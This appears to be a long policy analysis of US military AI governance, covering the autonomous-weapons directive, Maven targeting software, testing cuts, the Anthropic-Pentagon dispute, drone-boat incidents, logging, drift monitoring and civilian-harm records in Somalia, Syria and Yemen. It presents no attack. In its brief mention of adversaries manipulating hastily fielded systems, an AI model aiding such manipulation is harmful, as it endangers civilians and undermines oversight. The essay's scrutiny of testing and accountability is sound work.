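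The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so an evaluator should ask which version applies before relying on the 2023 text.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then close their bases to US forces (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). An enemy might provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

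The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The defense secretary could then no longer remove the review by rewriting a directive. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

### Targeting software outside the directive

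The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that ranks targets but does not launch weapons therefore needs no approval from the three officials, even if commanders strike hundreds of the sites it proposes. The law of war and the ordinary rules on purchasing and cybersecurity still apply.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking selected ones. Oddly, the rules on testing and clear displays apply if a drone's own software ranks the vehicles it sees, but not if the same model ranks the same vehicles on a server at headquarters. The headquarters software usually isn't considered part of a weapon system, though a lawyer could argue that it is, because the Pentagon's dictionary includes related equipment in the term.

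It is reasonable to leave most such software out of review, because a person makes the decision, most staff software is harmless, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not review every program that sorts reports. But a narrower rule could cover the few programs that name a person or place to strike. The Minab school shows how much harm an unchecked entry on a target list can do.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's article notes that it is also unclear where AI agents that plan and propose operations belong. The question became more urgent in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger part in choosing targets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

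Britain's 2024 rules, known as JSP 936, apply to AI across defence, not just in weapons, and include software that only advises. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. On paper, the rules' breadth avoids the American gap, but broad rules can become routine paperwork, and outsiders can't see how strictly Britain applies them.

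### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

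Before the conference, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called for talks on a new treaty protocol. It argued that users of these weapons will probably not know whom or what they will hit, or when and where. A group of government experts finished three years of preparatory work on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the group's final report was much weaker than earlier drafts, but a record number of states supported negotiating a binding text.

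The conference works by consensus, so one state can hold up the result. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in March the chair of the talks said agreement was difficult even on non-binding elements. The draft under discussion at the time called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is about as flexible as the American phrase. It covered systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If the final text keeps that scope, it will exclude decision-support software, as Directive 3000.09 does.

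### Pressure to move faster

Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, sets testing standards for autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons under its oversight met them, and decides which later changes need new tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

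The complaint about duplication has some merit, because the armed services run many tests themselves. But a service that has spent years asking for a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass, and DOT&E was the office most able to disagree with the service.

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 puts further pressure on testing by calling for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. A tester who needs 3,000 independent trials would have to run 100 a day, with no time to set up or to study the results. The strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a law, so the board could in principle waive parts of it,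 unless Congress passes the Senate committee's draft.

The June memorandum supports both sides of the argument. It calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", but also requires rigorous testing and standard test methods. It doesn't explain what should happen when the tests take longer than the deadline allows.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it its own lasting place in the budget. Permanent status has safety advantages because a stable office can keep test data and retest each version. But it also makes the system much harder to withdraw if the results are bad.

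Newer orders concern drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that calls for a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the Geneva text is due. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate any powers he already has if Congress does not act in time. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate memo meant to speed up the long approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

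Rivals add to the pressure. US military leaders have said they may have to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A drone like the Russian V2U strengthens that argument, but it doesn't make an American system more reliable.

### The Anthropic dispute

On the same day as the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it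 did not want weapons without human involvement, but that suppliers could not decide which lawful operations it may conduct. It then took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a point, because they were arguing about different things. The Pentagon was right that elected governments have good reason not to give a company a veto over military operations. Anthropic's warning about reliability deserves weight because the company knew its model well and risked losing a large customer. But the warning gave no error rates for any weapons task, so it was a reason to run tests and could not replace them. Anthropic's objection, like the directive, covered weapons that fire by themselves but not systems that help commanders choose targets, as Claude was already doing in Maven.

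The June memorandum makes such refusals less likely. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change a military AI system without the government's approval, and to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that accountability for AI now lies with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This can work well if the chain of command has strong testers of its own, so the cuts at DOT&E are worrying.

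### What early use revealed

In a September 2025 memo, the US Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated a prototype command network from Anduril, Palantir and other companies "very high risk". Any authorised user could reach all its applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code. The Army and Anduril replied that the memo described an early version and that they had since dealt with its findings.

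A review found the problems and the developers had a chance to fix them, which supporters of fast fielding can fairly call a success. But the faults were basic. Military networks are normally required to control who may see what, and the developers could have found that this control was missing without involving soldiers.

Reuters reported that during a 2025 US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another rammed its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. A mix of software failures and human error caused these incidents. The Wall Street Journal reported that in another exercise, more than a dozen boats rejected commands and went idle as a safety measure, which left them drifting in the way of other vessels. Testing each boat's software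 separately would probably not have revealed that an idle boat is a hazard to a fleet. None of these incidents killed anyone, largely because they happened in trials.

Ukraine deliberately improves its weapons in combat. Units report faults to manufacturers, who may change the software within days. Since 2025, a government programme has invited foreign companies to send weapons to be tested at the front. Combat tests are demanding. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed their targets. Peacetime trials had not prepared the drones for Russian jamming.

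This method works best when errors do little harm and are easy to see. A small drone that misses a trench costs its unit perhaps a few hundred dollars, and the crew knows at once. If a targeting platform labels a clinic as a barracks, the error may go uncorrected, because the missile hits its assigned target and the operator's screen shows a success. Many parts of Ukraine's front line also have few civilians left, unlike a city on the first day of an air campaign. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence for fielding jam-resistant guidance early, but much weaker evidence for doing the same with software that chooses buildings or people.

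### Weighing delay against error

People can die because a system is delayed, and sometimes a force can estimate how many. Suppose 200 drones attack a base each month, and 20 get past the present defences but only 10 would get past a new automatic system. If every two drones that get through kill one person on average, five more people die for each month of delay. Suppose also that 1,000 friendly flights with two people aboard pass within range each month, and that the present defences never hit them. The new system would kill as many people as it saves if it shot down 2.5 of those flights a month, or one in 400.

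By the rule of three, testers need about 1,200 passes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 400, and 3,000 for one in 1,000. At 50 passes a day, the shorter test takes 24 days and the longer one takes 60. If the system works, waiting the extra 36 days means about six more deaths. A force might reasonably field it before the longer test ends, though the expected benefit should exceed the expected harm by some margin.

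Demanding complete testing could therefore be a mistake for this system. To make the same calculation before approving early use, an official needs an estimate of current losses, a limit on the new harm, and enough trials to compare them. Without these, the official can only guess that delay would do more harm.

Counting total deaths gives each one equal weight, but fielding a system that is not fully tested shifts risk from one group to another. Soldiers at the base gain protection and have some say through their commanders. Passengers on a friendly aircraft or families beside a target gain little or nothing and never agreed to the trial. Doctors may not test a promising drug on people without their consent, even if it could save other patients. People exposed to the system's errors in war have no equivalent way to consent, so they depend on the force to set a stricter limit on the risk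 than its own advantage would require.

Temporary permission can also become permanent. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In late 2017, about a year before the deadline, it allowed commanders to keep using the older ones until it had enough replacements, and set no new date. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it could happen with any system that forces come to depend on, because withdrawing it then causes problems that didn't exist when they first asked for it.

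### Limited release, restricted targets, waivers and refusal

| Option | What it limits | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Number of people exposed to a fault | Rare faults take longer to appear | Software whose errors staff can see |
| Restricted targets | Harm from each error | Commanders loosen the limits under pressure | Weapons used against missiles, radars or ships, far from civilians |
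| Time-limited waiver | How long an unproven system stays in use | Renewal becomes routine | A specific emergency |
| Refusal | All errors the new system would add | Existing losses and errors continue | Systems that select people or that nobody can recall |

Decision-support software allows an unusually safe kind of limited release. Staff can run it beside the existing process for several weeks and record its recommendations without acting on them. This produces wartime data without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. This trial can't show how people will behave once they rely on the recommendations, so the next step is to let a few units use the software.

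A small release also finds fewer faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 uses. A pilot unit that uses the system 50 times a week has a 39% chance of meeting the fault within ten weeks. A whole force that uses it 500 times a week would almost certainly meet the fault in that time, but on average about five times. Wide release is the faster way to learn if the fault only freezes a screen, but a small release is better if the fault could cause a strike on the wrong house, even though it takes longer to find the fault.

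Restricting targets works well when software or geography enforces the limit. A weapon that can attack only radar emitters inside a marked area of sea has few ways to kill a civilian. A written instruction to use a general-purpose classifier only on senior commanders is much weaker, because someone can quickly change it. The Israeli officers described such a change in the use of Lavender, with lower thresholds on days when targets ran short.

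A waiver should expire automatically, for example through a software licence that runs out. The June memorandum's exception for keeping a supplier that it would otherwise exclude is a useful model. The exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The 2023 directive's waiver for autonomous weapons has neither safeguard, so the government would supervise a supplier's contract more closely than an unreviewed weapon. A weapons waiver should also name the missing tests and require someone more senior to sign any renewal. Officials should decide on renewal well before the licence runs out, so that troops do not lose the weapon in the middle of a battle.

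Officials should refuse to field a system when an error could kill many people, nobody could stop it in time, and the force has no figures to weigh against that risk. On present evidence, this applies to language models in control of weapons and to classifiers that select individuals for attack without a full human check. An official who refuses should list the test results that would change the decision. Without that list, commanders have much more reason to ask for a waiver than for the tests.

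## Monitoring, investigation and the record of civilian harm

When a force fields a system before finishing its tests, much of the remaining evidence about it comes from real operations, provided someone records what the system does. US forces have not always done so, for example in the February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. When Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from military action, asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command could not tell whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes, which would mean it had no basis for the first answer.

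### What to record

Suppose software labels a lorry as a missile launcher and a crew destroys it. An investigator would need at least these entries:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed 3 May | Whether an update introduced the error |
| Input | Original video, with time, place and sensor | Whether a person could have seen that it was a lorry |
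| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 0.91 | Whether the software or a person applied the wrong label |
| What the operator saw | One cropped image and the label | Whether the screen left out contrary evidence |
| What the operator changed | Nothing | Whether anyone questioned the label |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Whether there was time for a real check |

The investigator would need the original video to tell whether the model or the camera was at fault. If no copy of the screen was kept, the operator might be blamed for missing a picture that the software never displayed. For a language model, the log should also include the exact question, the documents the model processed and its answer, because asking again may produce a different answer.

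Storage is a weak excuse for not keeping such logs. At 10 kilobytes of text per target, entries for all 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign would take up 130 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Video needs far more space, but a force could keep only the footage from the minutes around each decision.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars. The notice would help an investigation only if it stayed attached to the target file until the strike and investigators looked for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

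### How a slow decline would show

A model that fails suddenly attracts attention, but one that gets slightly worse each week may not. In this invented example, reviewers are also getting busier:

| | Start | Week 6 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Flags that reviewers reject | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| Median review time | 6 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| Wrong flags in an unhurried random check | 20% | 23% | 26% |

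The software is making more errors and hurried reviewers are catching fewer of them, so someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the software was improving. The random check reveals both problems because its staff have time to look properly.

If the share of flags that are wrong rises by half a percentage point a week, the change is hard to see in any single week. If staff check 400 flags a week and 20% are normally wrong, chance alone moves the weekly figure by about two points either way. An alarm set at three times that variation would go off at 26%, in week 12. Adding up each week's excess over 20% would detect the rise sooner, because after eight weeks the total would be 18 points, just above the 17 that the same rule would allow for chance. The alarm doesn't show the cause. The share may have risen only because the force moved to a place with fewer launchers, so the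 log should also record the terrain, weather and type of target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years on either side of that date. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, which cover strikes that local or other sources attribute to US forces.

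| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths, about 35 of 54, correspond to the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 or so additional deaths correspond to a rise in deaths per strike, which a few strikes on crowded places could explain.

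The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. If the fractions correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes before and 31 of 153 after, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser, and the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Forces also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, more deaths per strike, or both, without any AI.

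Maven may also have had little to do with many of the later strikes. Special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first, and Kraus writes that even after it became somewhat useful, more than half its detections were wrong. But Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, so its supporters would have wanted the rise in strikes. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. The Somalia figures don't support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

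The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars put the number of deaths as much as 6,800% higher. The command has since accepted a third death, from a strike near El Buur in April 2018, after staff re-examined the video with new methods, which they could do only because someone had kept it.

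Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures cannot be used to show that Maven increased harm either, and Shabibi acknowledges that secrecy about AI use makes its role nearly impossible to establish.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know for each strike whether Maven was running, whether it flagged the target, and whether the flag changed anyone's decision. They would also need the rules in force, the type of target and weapon, the number of people nearby, and the strikes that crews called off. They could then compare sites that had Maven with sites that followed the same rules but were still waiting for it. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, so this comparison may be possible with the classified records.

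Somalia alone had too few strikes, with 217 in four years. Researchers would need about 600 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of harmful strikes, so they would have to add strikes from Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Newer data has the same flaw as the old, because the strike rules changed just as Maven was spreading through the US military. On 30 January 2025, Trump restored the rules from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

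### The Barisha strike

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book.

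Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the only survivor, says he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

The military rejected the claim that these men were civilians. In a 2020 assessment, it said they had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning fire. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on a redacted copy of the assessment, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van turn towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead of it. The van drove 165 metres before an aircraft fired across the road at 11:27, about 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles (24 km) an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react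 on an unlit road. The military says troops had also fired near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says he saw no such warning.

Other evidence against the men was also thin. A pilot thought a second explosion showed that the van carried weapons, but the reviewers could not work out what had exploded. An analyst recommended a short top-secret annex on any intelligence that the men were fighters. In 2023 Central Command found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers doubted the witnesses' accounts but apparently never contacted Barakat.

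They also objected that photographs of the van lacked metadata, the hidden record of when and where someone took a picture. Social media services routinely remove this data. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars employee, reports that Airwars found no such objection in 93 earlier requests for information or about 1,300 earlier reviews. Few witnesses in a war zone could meet this standard if reviewers applied it generally.

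It was dark, the troops were near one of the world's most wanted men, and an unknown vehicle was approaching. They may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but that would not make the men in the van fighters. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the assessment didn't properly examine whether the troops had made a mistake. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the result.

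According to Shabibi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then had about a minute to decide what its occupants intended. The detection would count as a success in a test of the detector, but without it the van might have passed unnoticed. NPR does not mention AI in its account of the military's file, and no one can confirm from public logs that the vehicle Maven flagged was Barakat's van.

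### Who is left to investigate

The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and investigate it better. The staff who carried it out mapped civilian life around possible targets, questioned planned strikes and assessed reports of harm. By the time of the Iran war, their number had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the central office, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Central Command's team fell to one person, from 16 according to ProPublica or 10 according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

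Commanders had opposed closing the programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make US operations less efficient. But the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, before the cuts, the programme was slow to hire and its steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which tasks. But it also found that the programme had been making progress until early 2025. The Army then stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to open on 1 October 2025. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy declined to draw up a plan to ensure compliance.

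In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said Central Command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, and the command had almost nobody to look for civilian harm, so the single investigation is poor evidence that harm was rare.

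The centre's remaining staff have developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That could be valuable before a strike, but the published figure doesn't show whether the assessments were right. An April 2026 proposal would rebuild the wider programme with 70 full-time staff.

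### The Pentagon's count for 2025

In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes in Yemen. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) counts an incident when harm was "more likely than not". Nobody visited the three sites or interviewed witnesses, because the area was contested.

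The report gives inconsistent casualty figures for a strike near Saada. Its table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. Only the table's figures add up to the stated totals.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen in the same campaign, 71 more than the Pentagon. The two counts are close for the strikes both accept. At Ras Isa port the official toll is 80 and Airwars' minimum is 84, while in Sanaa the official toll is five and Airwars' initial estimate was three or four. Most of the gap comes from other incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) found civilian harm in at least 30, and the Pentagon was still assessing 15 cases in Yemen and three in Somalia. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's total also excludes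 deaths from the US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

The official US entries give the date, place, type of operation and number of casualties, but not whether AI helped to select the target. Adding that field would make comparisons like the Somalia one much easier. The United States still publishes more than most countries. Airwars says Britain has no system for tracking civilian casualties.

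### Pausing a system after grave harm

Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a mandatory pause when there is credible evidence of grave harm. The system would be suspended in comparable missions, and there would be an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. The idea resembles the "error budget" at some software companies, which stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed limit. The ICRC has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

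Suspending all of Maven in mid-campaign would be hard to enforce, since the system supported almost all US strikes in Iran. Staff would have to return to slower methods, which also produce errors. An enemy could also invent atrocities to get the system switched off. These are good reasons to make the pause narrow. After Minab, for example, a force could have suspended strikes on buildings whose target files relied on old observations, while still using the software against missiles in flight.

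The rule needs one trigger for severity and another for frequency. A single strike that kills many civilians should be enough to set off the first. The second covers smaller errors. If testers expected one wrong strike in 1,000, the force would expect two after 2,000 strikes. If that rate were right, six or more would occur in only about one in 60 such campaigns, so the sixth should start a review. The severity trigger shouldn't wait for a finding that harm was more likely than not, which can take months. A credible report that matches the time and place of a strike could justify a short pause, and an officer who overrides the pause should have to sign a written reason.

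### Reporting mistakes and paying for them

A force should collect near misses, such as the Israeli mistranslation that turned "payment" into "payload", because serious harm may be too rare to provide enough lessons. Civil aviation in the United States has done this since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, which gives people who report unintentional mistakes some protection from penalties. The same approach could work for targeting if staff who report a wrong label are not singled out for punishment, but deliberate wrongdoing needs a separate investigation.

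Crootof points out that an accident may involve neither a war crime nor a breach of international law by a state, which leaves injured civilians with no legal claim to compensation. She argues for mechanisms that would compensate them anyway and give forces a reason to prevent accidents. US commanders may offer payments as a gesture of sympathy, but no law requires it. They decided against payments for all three Yemen strikes. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence but, his brother says, no money from the US military.

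Payments could help families a great deal without changing military behaviour much. At $10,000 for each of the 153 deaths, the total would be about $1.5 million, less than the price of a typical Tomahawk missile. A claim also forces someone to investigate, which may give the military a stronger incentive to change than the payment does.

### What secrecy protects

Much of this information is secret. The US military classifies which strikes used Maven, and the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the model's confidence threshold, or the weather in which it fails, could hide from it, and publishing the intelligence behind a target might expose an informant.

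These reasons don't apply equally to every record. Inspectors with security clearance can examine full logs without publishing them. The public could receive delayed yearly totals of AI-assisted strikes, rejected recommendations and civilian deaths, without details of sensors or locations. The fact that AI helped with a strike is often even less sensitive. Central Command's technology officer told Bloomberg about AI's role within weeks of the strike that killed al-Rawi.
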